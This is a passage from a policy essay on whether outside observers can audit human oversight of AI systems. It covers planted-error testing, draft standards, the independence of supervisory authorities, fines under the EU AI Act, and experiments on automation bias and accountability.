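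Sometimes the observer can avoid the question by testing for consistency. In the hiring example, poor sound makes the system's transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. The observer could submit the same interview twice, once with clear sound and once with bad sound, and see whether the hiring manager notices that the second score is too low. The observer doesn't need to know how good the applicant is, because microphone quality shouldn't affect the score.

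Fairness between groups is harder still to assess. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. An observer that picked one would be making a political choice, and so would an observer that set the pass mark. The legal working group at the seminar concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. An observer can show that the office's reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors, but a parliament or a standards body has to decide whether that is enough.

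### When a planted case could hurt someone

AESIA's example of an insulin pump shows why planted errors can be dangerous in live work. The system proposes a wrong dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor is supposed to notice and correct it. If she misses it in a live case, the patient may inject the wrong dose.

The danger of testing reviewers with fake cases depends on whether their responses can affect real people. A fictional benefit claimant loses nothing when a reviewer wrongly confirms the flag against her, as long as someone removes the file before the payment system acts on it. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the picture was false. Air traffic control doesn't allow this because a controller who reacts to a fake aircraft may neglect a real one, so controllers should be tested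 in a simulator.

A welfare office could run live tests safely if the observer used only invented people, kept the list of planted files from the reviewers, and had a technician block any payment or letter linked to those files. The reviewers' representatives should know that the tests take place, but not when. AESIA's ban on live tests is sensible where insulin is involved, but for paperwork it protects no particular person and rules out the most realistic test available.

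### The standards in late 2026

An audit needs a standard, but no European standard for human oversight is ready. In December 2025 AESIA still referred to a single draft standard, prEN 18229-1, that covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standards bodies have since split the work. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes Part 2 as covering transparency.

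Part 3, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The draft's contents list is more promising than a bare checklist, with clauses on how quickly a person must be able to react, on overload, and on what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible. One clause is titled "Testing for automation bias", so the drafters evidently think that awareness of the bias isn't enough. But the next topic begins on the same page, so the clause is well under a page long and could hardly specify how many errors to plant, how to choose them and what share overseers must catch.

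DIN's contents list also divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these obviously describes an office that must confirm each flag before anything happens. This is consistent with Baum and Laux's reading of Article 14 as a switch rather than a gate, but it leaves the welfare office without a clear category.

The draft is probably also aimed at the wrong party for an observer's purposes. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), which registered Part 3 as a project in March, says it is mainly for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A software company could follow the standard closely and still sell its product to an office with five reviewers for 10,000 flags.

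In November 2025, ISO/IEC released a draft of a separate international text, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, with comments due by 16 February 2026. An operator that followed it would have a good argument to make to an inspector, but wouldn't get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a European standard officially adopted for the AI Act.

Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete, testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards as the best possible. Small firms, on the other hand, can't tell whether they comply and may give up on a useful system. In late 2026 an observer could measure the welfare office's detection rate quite well, but would have more trouble proving that a rate of 40 per cent breaks the law.

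### Evidence that would settle the question

An ordinary experiment with thirty offices that do similar work could test whether an outsider can tell if oversight works. In each office, one team would score the office with a checklist, a second would plant 100 errors in live work, and a third would re-examine a large random sample of real decisions without knowing the other results. Chance would move an office's planted-error score by about five points either way, which is small enough to rank offices whose true detection rates range from 20 to 80 per cent.

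If the offices that catch more planted errors also miss fewer real ones, an outsider can measure oversight with a test of about 100 hours. If the checklist scores also predict how many real errors an office misses, the observer can use them instead and save most of the cost of the test. If neither predicts this, the sceptics would be right, and an observer could do little more than enforce minimum staffing. Another group of offices could be told about the test in advance, to show how much people improve when they know.

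*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that research on oversight in real settings has barely started. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable, which would make it easier to plant errors.

Until someone runs the experiment, the arithmetic justifies only limited confidence that an outsider can tell whether oversight works. An outsider can recognise bad oversight with a few dozen planted files where errors are common and the right answer is clear, as in the welfare office. But an observer's tests cannot verify good oversight where errors are rare or people disagree about what counts as one. The high-risk rules start in December 2027, which leaves about a year to run the experiment before inspectors have to choose a method.

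## Can the authority be independent and competent?

An inspector who plants errors in a welfare office's files has to be able to write convincing cases. She also has to be free to report a bad result when the minister responsible for the office would prefer a good one.

In the invented audit, twelve more reviewers would cost the office 576,000 euros a year. If the minister responsible for the office also appoints the observer's head, approves the observer's budget and can reorganise it, she has a motive and the means to make the next order milder. She may never need to give an instruction, because the head knows she will decide whether to reappoint him.

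### The parts of independence

It helps to break independence into arrangements that anyone can look up in a statute, a budget or a staff list.

| Part | What to look up | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the head, and from which candidates | A minister appoints a former adviser without a competition |
| Term and dismissal | How long the term lasts, whether it is renewable, and the grounds for removal | The head softens a report in the year before his reappointment |
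| Budget | Who sets it, and for how many years | The budget shrinks after a critical report on the tax office |
| Instructions | Whether a minister can direct the observer, overturn its decisions or demand information about them | The ministry asks to see a finding before the panel has decided |
| Movement of staff | Waiting periods before and after working for an inspected organisation | An inspector discusses a job with the software company she is inspecting |
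| Agenda | Whether the observer can open cases on its own initiative | Complaints about two banks take up the whole year |

Strength in one part doesn't make up for weakness in another. A head with a secure nine-year term can do little with only three inspectors, and a well-funded authority is no use to claimants if a minister can cancel its orders.

### Three rulings on data protection authorities

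EU courts have tested some of these parts. The 1995 data protection directive, replaced in 2018, required national supervisory authorities to act "with complete independence". The European Commission sued three states for breaking this rule and won each time.

In Germany, commissioners responsible only to their parliaments supervised public bodies, while the authorities that supervised private companies were subject to scrutiny by the governments of the Länder, the German states. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), Germany argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that a supervisor needs independence from the companies it supervises, and that state scrutiny was only the administration checking itself. It added that the system had worked for almost 30 years. The Court replied that "complete" independence includes independence from the state, because a Land government could influence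 the authorities' decisions, or even cancel and replace those decisions.

The Court accepted that the governments only wanted to keep the authorities within the law. But it pointed out that a government can have its own interests. It may share a project with a company under supervision, want a company's data for tax or police purposes, or want to protect a large local employer. The "mere risk" of political influence was therefore enough to break the rule. An authority that expects interference may decide as the government would like before anyone asks, which the Court called "prior compliance". People must also have no reason to suspect the authority of taking sides.

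Under this standard, the Commission did not have to prove that any Land had ever improperly influenced a decision. Such proof would be hard to find, since prior compliance involves no letter or phone call that could serve as evidence. Applied to an observer, the same standard would make the minister's power over the welfare office's inspectors objectionable from the first day.

Austria's data protection commission looked more independent on paper. Its six members took no instructions, and professional bodies, the Länder and the president of the supreme court proposed five of them. In the Court's *Commission v Austria* (2012), the judges nevertheless found three faults:

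- The member who ran the daily business was a federal official, and his superior in the civil service could assess him for promotion. In practice he had always come from the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's office.
- Officials of the Chancellery staffed the commission's office, although the commission was supposed to supervise the Chancellery.
- The Chancellor had an unconditional right to be told about every aspect of the commission's work at any time.

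A new observer could easily repeat the second fault. The Austrian members worked part-time, so the Court reasoned that they depended heavily on their staff. An observer might have a panel of respected professors who meet once a month and decide on findings drafted by borrowed ministry officials. The panel would be independent, but it would see only what the officials chose to put in the file.

The Court was less strict about money. Austria could keep the commission within a ministry's budget, as long as the way it provided staff and equipment didn't prevent the commission from acting independently.

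Hungary forced out its data protection supervisor almost three years before his term ended. It had appointed him in September 2008 for six years, but he had to leave at the end of 2011 when a constitutional reform replaced his office with a new authority. The president appointed another man, whom the prime minister had proposed, to head the new authority for nine years.

Hungary argued that states may choose how to organise supervision, that the new authority was free in its work, and that the old supervisor hadn't wanted the new post. It also said it could not comply with a ruling against it, because reinstating him would mean dismissing his successor early, the same infringement it was accused of. The Court rejected all of these arguments in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). A state may reorganise its supervisory authority, but it must respect the term it has promised and the legal grounds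 for ending that term, because otherwise every head would work under the threat of being removed early through a reorganisation.

The ruling came in April 2014, more than two years after the supervisor had left and less than six months before his term would have ended. The court declared that Hungary had broken the law but did not specify what Hungary had to do about it. The precedent could give future heads some reassurance, but it did little to help the supervisor who had lost his post.

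The three judgments deal mainly with instructions, staffing and dismissal. They allow a government or parliament to appoint the head and a ministry to hold the budget, and they set no rule for inspectors who leave to join the companies they inspected. An observer could comply with all three judgments and still lack the money to carry out inspections.

### What the AI Act asks, and Italy's choice

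The Court based its rulings on data protection law, and the later two also on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires an independent authority for personal data. The Charter has no such requirement for AI. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", which describes how an authority should work, but it is arguable whether the authority may be part of the government.

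While the Act was still a draft, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) and the board that brings together the national data protection authorities (EDPB) asked in their *Parere congiunto 5/2021* (2021) for a clear statement that supervisors are independent in their supervision and enforcement. They also wanted each state to give the job to its data protection authority, which already had to meet the Court's standard. They objected to the Commission's leading role on the planned European board for AI because they thought that body should also be free of political influence.

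The final Act requires states to choose a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. This requirement does not cover public benefits. A state may therefore let an agency close to the government supervise the AI in the government's own welfare office, if the agency can show that it works independently.

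Italy chose agencies of this kind. A law of September 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency the market surveillance authority and put the Agency for Digital Italy in charge of approving the bodies that certify products. The prime minister appoints the head of the cybersecurity agency and can remove him. Under the reasoning in the Hungarian case, that power alone would disqualify a data protection authority. The European Commission had reminded Italy of the stricter conditions for policing, migration and justice when it commented on the bill in November 2024.

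Supporters of the agencies can say that both already have technical staff, and that a new authority would have spent its first two years finding offices and recruiting. Governments also want to keep control of security. The data protection authority, however, thought it was better placed. The coalition behind Hermes Center's March 2024 proposal wanted neither. It expected the Agency for Digital Italy to be busy with electronic health records, digital identity and the European digital wallet, and feared that an existing body would consider AI only in relation to its traditional subject.

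The coalition's design covers several rows of the table. Parliament would choose the members through a transparent procedure, and no minister would be responsible for the authority's work. The members would serve longer than a parliament does. The coalition's model is Italy's anti-corruption authority, whose members serve a single six-year term while a parliament normally lasts five years, so no majority can count on replacing them. The authority would also need enough trained staff and salaries to match.

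The coalition lists cooperation with the government on industrial policy among the authority's tasks, but this fits badly with the others. An official who has helped a software company grow may find it harder to order its customers to stop using the product. Whatever its legal form, the authority should not be responsible for promoting AI.

It is too early to say whether the Italian agencies will be lenient, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. But the arrangement invites suspicion, and the Court treated suspicion as a harm in itself. If the cybersecurity agency cleared a ministry's benefits system, a claimant would have reason to suspect leniency even if the decision was right.

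### Too many complaints and too few people

An authority that is legally protected from interference still needs money to pay its inspectors. For a 2024 report on data protection in practice, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff of the data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Many described a shortage of people and money, even though EU law obliges states to provide enough of both. Authorities also had trouble competing with private companies for technical specialists. These are the authorities' own accounts, and public bodies have a reason to say they need more money, but the accounts agree closely across countries.

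The report also found that handling complaints left authorities little time for investigations of their own choosing. An authority can therefore have the legal right to set its own agenda but lack the time to pursue it. This would be a particular problem for an observer, because the operators it most needs to visit attract few complaints. A statute could reserve a share of working hours, say 40 per cent, for cases the observer selects itself.

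The authority's staff would not be expensive for a public budget. At the reviewers' salary of 4,000 euros a month, the 45 inspectors needed to cover 4,000 operators with checklists and some tests would cost 2.16 million euros a year. Experts, lawyers and offices would add considerably to that, and salaries high enough to attract people who can test software might double it.

### The board that inspects the auditors

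The United States has had a similar observer in auditing for more than two decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, as an AI observer would check those who oversee AI. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting fraud. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean result in a review published weeks after Enron's bankruptcy.

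Listed companies and securities brokers pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory fee, so its income doesn't depend on the firms it inspects. The SEC approves the budget, which was about $400 million for 2025. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

The inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, meaning that the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a company's accounts may be right even if the auditor didn't check them properly.

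The board's worst scandal began when the accounting firm KPMG hired board staff who knew which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. An employee still at the board passed on further lists, and the firm could then improve those files before the inspectors arrived. Prosecutors brought charges in 2018, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An observer that plants errors in live work would be just as vulnerable, because a list of the files with planted errors would be valuable to an operator that expects to fail. Few people should have the list, and inspectors who leave should wait before joining a company they inspected.

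The board is also much less secure than a European data protection authority. Congress had allowed the SEC to dismiss board members only for serious reasons, and the president couldn't freely dismiss the SEC's commissioners either. In contrast to the German ruling three months earlier, the US Supreme Court held in June 2010 that this double protection took too much power from an elected president. Since then, the SEC has been able to remove board members at will.

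The SEC has used that power. It replaced the whole board in 2017, removed the chair in 2021, and got the next chair to resign in July 2025. Earlier that year, the House of Representatives had voted to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate on a procedural rule. The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 per cent and named a new chair and three new members in January 2026.

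Both courts weighed the risk that an authority nobody can dismiss will ignore the voters against the risk that one the government can dismiss will be afraid to annoy it. The board's record suggests that inspectors can publish embarrassing findings for years without strong protection against dismissal. But those findings embarrassed accounting firms, which don't appoint the SEC. An observer of public welfare offices would embarrass the government itself, so the European rule suits it better.

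### New York City's hiring law

An authority can fail without any sign of political pressure, as a New York City agency's experience with regulating hiring software shows. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* explains that Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless someone has audited it for bias and candidates have been told about it. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

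The employer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law does not regulate the quality of human oversight, but the human's role determines whether the law applies. A tool is covered if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a person's judgment. An employer that says its recruiters give the score the same weight as several other factors is not covered.

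*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that investigators checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted the required notice. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law and how many were exempt, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

In June 2025 the department's head, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous city government had provided no new resources for the task (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department's approach put education first and that it hadn't received a significant number of complaints.

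Six months later the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's work up to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The auditors also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department.

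The hotline result changes the meaning of Mayuga's remark about complaints, because if three in four go astray, receiving few complaints is weak evidence of how employers behave. An observer that relied on complaints would need to test its own phone line in the same way.

If all 17 potential problems were real, the department caught about 6 per cent of them, a worse result than that of the invented welfare office's reviewers. Some of the 17 may turn out to be harmless, though. The poor result was partly due to neglected procedure. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. Mayuga said that office had advised on the rules, so the department could have got some expertise by asking.

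It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It will train staff to handle complaints, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The city will decide whether it gets the money to do this.

An observer of human oversight would need more skills than the ones this department lacked. Its inspectors would have to understand the AI system, test people without fooling themselves, and know the work under review well enough to say which flags were wrong. Hardly anyone has all of these skills, so the observer would have to hire different specialists and keep them long enough to work as a team. A statute can forbid a minister to interfere, but it can't create such a team, and the New York case suggests that incompetence may be a more common failure than interference. Incompetence is also harder to notice from outside,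 because when an authority approves 31 out of 32 companies, it looks as though nearly all of them are following the rules.

### Who checks the observer?

Employers' auditors had checked the software, the city department was supposed to check the employers, and the state's auditors checked the department. If overseers need an observer because people can be careless or biased, the observer needs one for the same reason, which raises the question of where the checking should end.

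Jesús Salgado-Criado, a management scholar in Madrid, thinks a structure of this kind is normal. His *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the theory of control systems. In a factory, managers steer production, and a quality committee watches whether their steering works and corrects it if it doesn't. He calls oversight "meta-control", a control system for the control system. The committee and everything it watches can be part of a larger control loop under the board of directors, and laws and regulators form further loops around the company.

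His terms differ from those of the AI Act. He regards a person who takes part in every decision as a component of the control system, so in his sense the overseer in the welfare office would be the team leader or the observer, not the five reviewers. He argues that putting a person into the loop only to hold her responsible hides who made the decisions, which is close to Elish's complaint about crumple zones.

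Salgado-Criado also says that when a level is missing, a higher one may take over without having planned to, probably late and clumsily. In the welfare office, where nobody supervised the reviewers properly, the appeal courts would become the overseers by default, one claimant at a time. His framework draws on interviews with ten managers in Spain, mostly about pricing and forecasting in airlines, hotels, shops and banks. He didn't study how public authorities check one another.

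The framework makes the regress seem less worrying, because each loop can be much smaller than the one inside it. Suppose every checker re-examines 5 per cent of the cases handled by the checker below, and re-examining a case takes as much work as deciding it. The first checker adds 5 per cent to the original work, the second 0.25 per cent, and the third 0.0125 per cent. Even an endless chain would add only 0.05 / (1 − 0.05), or about 5.3 per cent. A real chain can stop after two or three levels and lose almost none of the checking.

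Cost is therefore a minor problem, but the checkers may make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss half of all bad cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, one bad case in eight gets past all three. If all three rely on the same misleading file from the welfare office, they may miss the same half, in which case the second and third add nothing. This is a reason to prefer checkers who look at different evidence and answer to different people.

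The institutions that could check an observer differ in what they can check. Courts hear from operators who think an order went too far. Unless claimants can sue too, courts seldom hear about an observer that did too little, because operators have no reason to complain about leniency. Parliaments set the observer's powers and budget and can question its head in public. Audit offices can find laziness, as the comptroller did in New York. Observers in other countries can judge the technical work, for example by re-examining the same 480 files.

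None of these checks should give anyone control over individual cases. Germany argued before the Court of Justice that democracy requires officials to obey a government that answers to parliament. The Court replied that independent authorities are compatible with democracy as long as courts can review their decisions. It called a complete absence of parliamentary influence "inconceivable" and said that parliament may, for example, appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require it to report on its work. The Court rejected the Land governments' scrutiny because it let them influence or replace the authorities' decisions. So an audit office may write that the observer's samples are too small, but it shouldn't be able to change the observer's finding on the welfare office.

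Peer review can be too lenient, as Deloitte's clean report on Arthur Andersen illustrates. Two bodies that inspect each other can both gain by being gentle. Three can avoid this by forming a ring, in which the Dutch observer inspects the Portuguese one, the Portuguese inspects the Finnish and the Finnish inspects the Dutch. If the Portuguese go easy on the Finns, the Finns can't return the favour, because the Dutch inspect the Portuguese. All three would have to agree to be lenient, and publishing the reviews would make such an agreement harder to hide.

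Oversight bodies can check one another in a ring, with none at the top, as long as each expects that another can find its mistakes and has a reason to report them. Constitutions work in much the same way, since judges can strike down a parliament's law and parliament can write a new one. The arrangement breaks down if one party gains control of every body in the ring. Hungary came close, because the government that ended the supervisor's term also had the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to rewrite the constitution. The checks that still worked were outside the country, in the Commission and the Court of Justice, which is a good reason to include at least one foreign member among an observer's reviewers.

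Even a good auditor may have to follow up several times. The New York comptroller's office also audited how city agencies govern their AI, and made recommendations in 2023. According to City & State (2026), the city had carried out only some of them by April 2026.

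## Do sanctions make oversight better?

The New York comptroller could only make recommendations. Agencies would find it harder to stall an observer that could fine them or stop their systems. But sanctions are worth having only if they lead overseers to catch more errors, and no published study seems to have measured that directly. The nearest evidence comes from workplace safety inspections, experiments on accountability, and fines under data protection law.

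### The arithmetic of deterrence

An organisation that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected fine exceeds what it saves by breaking the rule:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authority catches the organisation in a given year, F is the fine, and G is the year's saving.

Suppose the welfare office could hire five more reviewers for 250,000 euros a year, including some training. An authority that can audit 80 of 4,000 operators a year gives each of them a 2 per cent chance of an audit. To deter the office from saving the 250,000 euros, the fine must exceed 250,000 / 0.02, or 12.5 million euros. If the chance were 20 per cent, anything above 1.25 million would do. Decent review would take 12 more reviewers, at 576,000 euros a year, which raises the fines further:

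| Yearly chance of being caught | Fine needed if five reviewers are missing | Fine needed if twelve are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €12.5 million | €28.8 million |
| 5% | €5 million | €11.5 million |
| 20% | €1.25 million | €2.9 million |

These figures are so large because, with a 2 per cent chance of an audit each year, the office can expect to go 50 years before one, and it would save 12.5 million euros in that time.

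The formula assumes that an audit always finds the failure. If audits missed half the bad offices, every fine would have to double. On the other hand, the formula leaves out embarrassment and professional pride. A manager who reads that the next town's office paid a fine may also think her own chance of an audit is far above 2 per cent.

Raising the chance of detection is cheaper than the table might suggest. If the observer used the 100-hour test with planted errors instead of a full audit, 80 tests a year would take five inspectors and 800 would take 50. The 45 extra inspectors would cost 2.16 million euros a year in salaries, and the necessary fine would fall to a tenth of its size.

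### The fines in the AI Act

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines at three levels, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101*. The cap is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, 15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and 7.5 million or 1 per cent for incorrect or misleading information. The higher of the two amounts applies to a large company and the lower to a small one. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the middle cap covers the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, so it would apply to an operator that neglects human oversight.

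Deterring the welfare office would take a fine of 12.5 million euros, just under the 15 million ceiling. But an authority would struggle to defend that fine in court. It is five sixths of the maximum, for a shortfall of five reviewers, and penalties must be "effective, proportionate, and dissuasive", as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* notes. At a 2 per cent chance of detection, even the maximum fine deters only organisations that save less than 300,000 euros a year.

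The ceiling is much lower for small firms. A lender with a turnover of 20 million euros would pay at most 600,000 euros. At a 2 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is at most 12,000 euros a year, a quarter of one reviewer's salary.

The authority must also weigh the circumstances of each case, including whether the breach was intentional or negligent, whether the organisation reported it, and what it did to limit the harm (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 99*). An office that reports its own failure may therefore receive a smaller fine. Rewarding self-reporting makes sense when detection is rare, but an office with a 2 per cent chance of an audit still has little reason to report itself.

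*Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets each member state decide to what extent authorities may fine public bodies. A state could set the maximum very low, arguably even at zero. Fines would then not deter a public body, however often inspectors came.

Where a state allows fines on public bodies, a fine of 250,000 euros could take the money an office needs to hire the five reviewers it should have hired already. Data protection authorities in some EU countries have nevertheless taken enforcement action against government agencies, according to Daigle and Khan's *The Changing Tides of Data Protection Regulation and Enforcement in Europe*.

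### When an order does more than a fine

After a corrective order, a modest penalty is enough because the observer already knows about the breach and will come back, which makes the chance of detection close to 100 per cent. The office saves about 685 euros a day by not hiring five reviewers, so a penalty of 1,000 euros for each day it ignores the order would make hiring them cheaper. Such penalties don't always work quickly, as the Amsterdam case against Uber showed.

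An order affects only the offices the observer visits. A manager who expects nothing worse than an instruction to hire more people can save money by understaffing until it arrives. To influence offices it hasn't visited, the observer also needs a sanction for past failures.

That sanction could be compensation instead of a fine. The welfare office's reviewers missed about 600 wrong flags a month, and a wrongly stopped benefit costs a household 600 euros in the earlier example. If a statute let the observer order repayment for the last six months, the office would owe 2.16 million euros, enough to deter it if the chance of detection were 20 per cent. The money would go to the people the office had harmed, and national limits on fining public bodies might not apply.

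Suspension is a stronger penalty than a fine when an operator earns a lot from its system. If the small lender makes 60,000 euros a day on loans that its system approves, ten days of suspension would cost it as much as the highest possible fine. Suspension also protects applicants immediately. It is a poor choice when the system itself protects people, as the program that checks head scans does.

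### Safety inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency has chosen some of the firms it inspects at random, which let researchers measure the effect of inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency hadn't inspected. All were single-site firms in high-injury industries, and the data ran from 1996 to 2006. Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison firms and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The estimate for injuries is fairly uncertain, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 18 per cent. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or drove firms out of business.

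Reviewers disagree about how strong this evidence is. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) praises the study's randomised design, but a US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rates the causal evidence as only moderate. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they selected comparison firms with similar features, such as industry and region. Some of those firms may have been on the list but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably explain at least part of the fall in injuries.

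If an inspection reduced missed errors by the same 9.4 per cent, the welfare office's reviewers would miss about 544 wrong flags a month instead of 600, and their detection rate would rise from 33 to about 40 per cent. This would help the 56 people who kept their benefits, but the oversight would still be poor.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of sanctions. An employer with fewer injuries pays less in workers' compensation, so it has a reason to keep the improvements after the inspector leaves, whereas the welfare office gains almost nothing when its reviewers catch an error. The study also didn't separate the effect of penalties from the effect of a visit. Some firms may have improved because they feared a fine, and others because an inspector told them a machine needed a guard. The study compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, so it can't show how much the threat of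 an inspection improved safety in both groups.

### Accountability in the laboratory

A sanction against the office can improve the review if it leads to more reviewers. It may also help if reviewers check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Psychologists have studied this second possibility since the 1990s, mostly with flight simulations.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how strongly an automated aid can influence people. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed 3.92 times on average, although they knew that their gauges were always right. But over all 100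 events, the students with the aid performed better.

In a 2000 follow-up, *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants that they would be held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants checked the machine more and made fewer errors of both kinds. The welfare office instead holds its reviewers accountable for closing 100 files a day.

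In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case an outside threat would add little. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability removed the difference.

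Two newer experiments tested the idea in settings closer to AI oversight. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly students, picked the best five of ten job applicants with the help of a dashboard that had rated them. The ratings for each vacancy contained three planted errors. Participants who read that similar systems had made errors checked the ratings more thoroughly than a control group, but those who read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain their choices did not. Participants who checked more also chose better applicants.

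In the other experiment, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 96 licensed physicians to four groups of 24. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases and then saw advice from GPT-5.2.

| What the physicians read about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
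| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility whenever physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference, although with groups this small the true effect could be up to about nine percentage points in either direction. The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points. It may work less well after a thousand cases, because people may come to ignore it, as Liu and Wu mention. The physicians also made their own diagnosis before they saw the advice, so the two could conflict. A benefits reviewer sees the flag before she opens the file, so she may not form a separate judgment that could conflict with the flag and trigger a reminder.

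None of these experiments punished anyone. They show that telling people they are responsible often has no effect, and that holding them accountable for accuracy sometimes does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to expect a larger effect from real stakes. The four studies it reviewed that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many that did find it used online workers with no stake in the answer. But experts differ from online workers in knowledge as well as motivation, so the comparison can't show that stakes made the difference.

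Changing how staff work may be easier than changing their incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The welfare office's software creates this obstacle, because staff can confirm a flag with one click but must write an explanation to reject it. Ordering the office to remove the obstacle would probably improve oversight more than threatening staff with sanctions.

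### Fines under data protection law

European authorities have fined organisations under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, since 2018. The clearest evidence on the effect of enforcement comes from cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Anyone can see whether a banner has a button to reject tracking.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) compares how common that button was in different countries. Denmark had the highest average rate at 35 per cent, followed by France at 24 and Austria at 20, while Lithuania, Poland and Bulgaria stayed below 7. In France the number of compliant websites rose by 16 per cent in March 2022 and by a further 22 per cent by September. The study concludes that regulators' activity measurably affects compliance.

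It is harder to tell whether the fines did this. France imposed fines of 645 million euros in 43 cases, an average of 15 million, and Spain 37 million in 74 cases, an average of 500,000. Denmark had the best average rate but fined less than France in total. The study also counts published guidelines as regulatory activity, and a website owner may add a button after learning from a guideline that the law requires one.

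Studies of single fines have the same difficulty. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google 50 million euros, and usage of European websites was furthest below its expected level at about that time. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) warns that the timing doesn't show that the fine deepened the decline, which had started earlier.

Companies may fear investors more than regulators. According to the University of East Anglia, after the GDPR took effect, a data breach was associated with a fall of up to 5.3 per cent in the share price of firms under the law, compared with other firms. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* reports that firms under the law also had fewer breaches in the long term, but this is an effect of the whole law. *High-Profile GDPR Fines and Their Financial Impact on Listed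 Firms* (Pulcini, 2026) found that some companies' shares react strongly to a fine while others hardly move. A welfare office has no shares, so it doesn't face this pressure.

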